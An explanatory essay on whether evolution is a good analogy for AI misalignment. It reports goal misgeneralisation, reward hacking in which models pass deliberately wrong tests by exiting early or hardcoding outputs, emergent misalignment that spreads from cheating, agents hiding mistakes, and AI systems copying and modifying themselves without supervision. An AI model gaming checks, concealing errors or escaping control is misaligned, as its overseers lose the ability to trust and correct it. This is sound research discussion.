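Pope thinks learning within a person's lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution. Evolution built the brain's reward circuitry, and people then acquired their values from what they found rewarding. On this view, ice cream is a poor example of training gone wrong. Pope points out in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that ancestral humans never encountered it. Modern people learn to like ice cream because they find eating it rewarding, which is what one would expect from training on ice cream.

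He once estimated that human learning deserved about 60% of the weight in predictions about AI's values and human evolution about 4%, with the rest going to evidence such as economics and machine learning experiments. He later gave the experiments considerably more weight.

People don't simply come to want reward, either. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family, because they learned to love the relative and not the activity in their reward circuits. Pope finds this fairly reassuring. Someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to rid the world of dogs after becoming very powerful, so values can survive a large increase in ability.

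Pope argues that humans evolved only once, while billions of people have learned values. But those people have very similar reward circuits, so they provide little evidence about a learner with different rewards, such as an AI. When a reader asked what would happen if a snake with human-level intelligence grew up among people, Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things.

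*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that one example is enough to show that such a gap is possible, but denies that it shows how likely the gap is for AI today. The fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people might help someone predict the casualties of a future war, but it would be absurd to use it for a current war when there are reports from the front. Similarly, researchers now have trained AI systems that they can study directly.

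### Cheating on 103 programming problems

Early experiments with small agents showed the gap in a simple form. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct but the agent learned to pursue something that had merely accompanied it. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. Evolution could not have corrected the human taste for ice cream in this way, because ancestral environments contained none.

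Most of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says this happens partly because developers have to compress complicated human wishes into a single score or a pass-or-fail test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reward hacking even in very simple grid-based worlds, and concludes that it results from training capable models on imperfect proxies, not from particular training choices.

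*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, exploited flaws substantially more often. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

Reward hacking by itself is weak evidence for the evolution argument. A model that cheats because cheating was rewarded has learned the behaviour it was trained on, so the fault is in the reward. Evidence for the argument has to show that training on one behaviour produces others that nobody rewarded.

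*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) looked for this. The experimenters took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, as if a test required 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program fails such a test, but a program can pass by ending before the test runs, or by recognising the test's inputs and printing the expected outputs. The experimenters trained models on these problems in a single pass of 24 steps. As a control, they trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed. They repeated each condition four or five times because runs can differ by chance.

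Before this training, some of the models had also learned from about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models still showed emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour in areas that the training did not cover. The documents might have prevented this if models misbehave more widely because they have come to see themselves as cheats. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that misbehaviour spread in a similar way after they trained models on real programming environments that the company had used.

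The wording of a prompt can matter more than those documents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five kinds of prompt, ranging from "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that giving a model permission to cheat during training, in one sentence, greatly reduced the spread to other behaviour, although the reward and the cheating itself stayed the same.

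Evolution gave no reason to expect this, since telling a squirrel why it hides nuts would not change what its descendants want. Cheating may lead to other bad behavior in a language model because the model learned from human writing, in which people who cheat against instructions often do other bad things too. If so, this partly supports Barnett and colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail, flattery and cheating by AI systems as signs of "alien drives", and Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are thoroughly human. But even human vices would be dangerous in a system more powerful than any person.

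*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one way for developers to limit the problem. It found that the direction of changes to a model stays roughly the same during honest training but shifts sharply when the model starts to cheat. Restricting changes to the directions seen in honest training substantially delayed cheating. Safety training is less dependable because it can make harmful behaviour more or less likely, depending on how the environment is designed (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026).

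Experiments now provide direct evidence that gradient descent can produce behaviour nobody rewarded, whereas evolution provided only an analogy. They also provide evidence that the result depends on details developers control, which counts against the claim that a model will be misaligned however they train it. The experiments don't show that the models have stable goals they would pursue across many situations, as a person wants children or ice cream. They also don't show what a far more capable model would do.

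### Will competition breed selfish AI?

A different argument from evolution would apply even if training worked perfectly. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He says they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, developers copy features of one generation into the next, and some systems spread more than others. Since natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, he expects it to produce selfish AI. He predicts that companies and governments will hand decisions to the most effective agents, and that "those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints."

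The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but reject the conclusion, because the conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders chose many of them for meekness and killed those that attacked people. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems such as GPT-5 are domesticated, because developers decide which models to build.

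Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They claim only that the result depends on what the selectors want, and few buyers want an AI that puts itself first.

Hendrycks answers that competition prevents people from choosing what they want. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards.

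An AI's faults may be easier to hide than a plane crash, though. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use conceal their mistakes, and that customers, seeing cleaner reports, keep or copy them at a 20% higher rate than honest agents. After 25 rounds, nearly half of the agents would conceal mistakes, although no customer wanted that. Human choice can therefore favour deception when people select on what they see. Boudry and Friederich doubt that such a trait could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Developers are likely to do this with a fault that eventually causes visible damage, but less likely with one that keeps customers happy, such as flattery.

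They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. But breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA, and their method mostly succeeded, although some potato varieties turned out poisonous. Domestication can also be shallow. Boudry (2025), in a popular version of the argument, notes that after thousands of years of breeding, dogs still sometimes bite and frightened cattle still fight for their lives.

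Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems go feral by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. Selection would then favour whatever helped the systems survive and multiply. An agent could start this process without being selfish, for instance by copying itself to finish a task sooner. If the copies reproduced once a day, a thousand generations would take less than three years, compared with about 25,000 years for humans. Selection requires differences between the copies, so the agents would also have to change along the way, perhaps by training themselves or rewriting their own instructions. Such agents might plan their own changes, and what their descendants were like would then depend on what the first agents wanted as well as on which ones survived.
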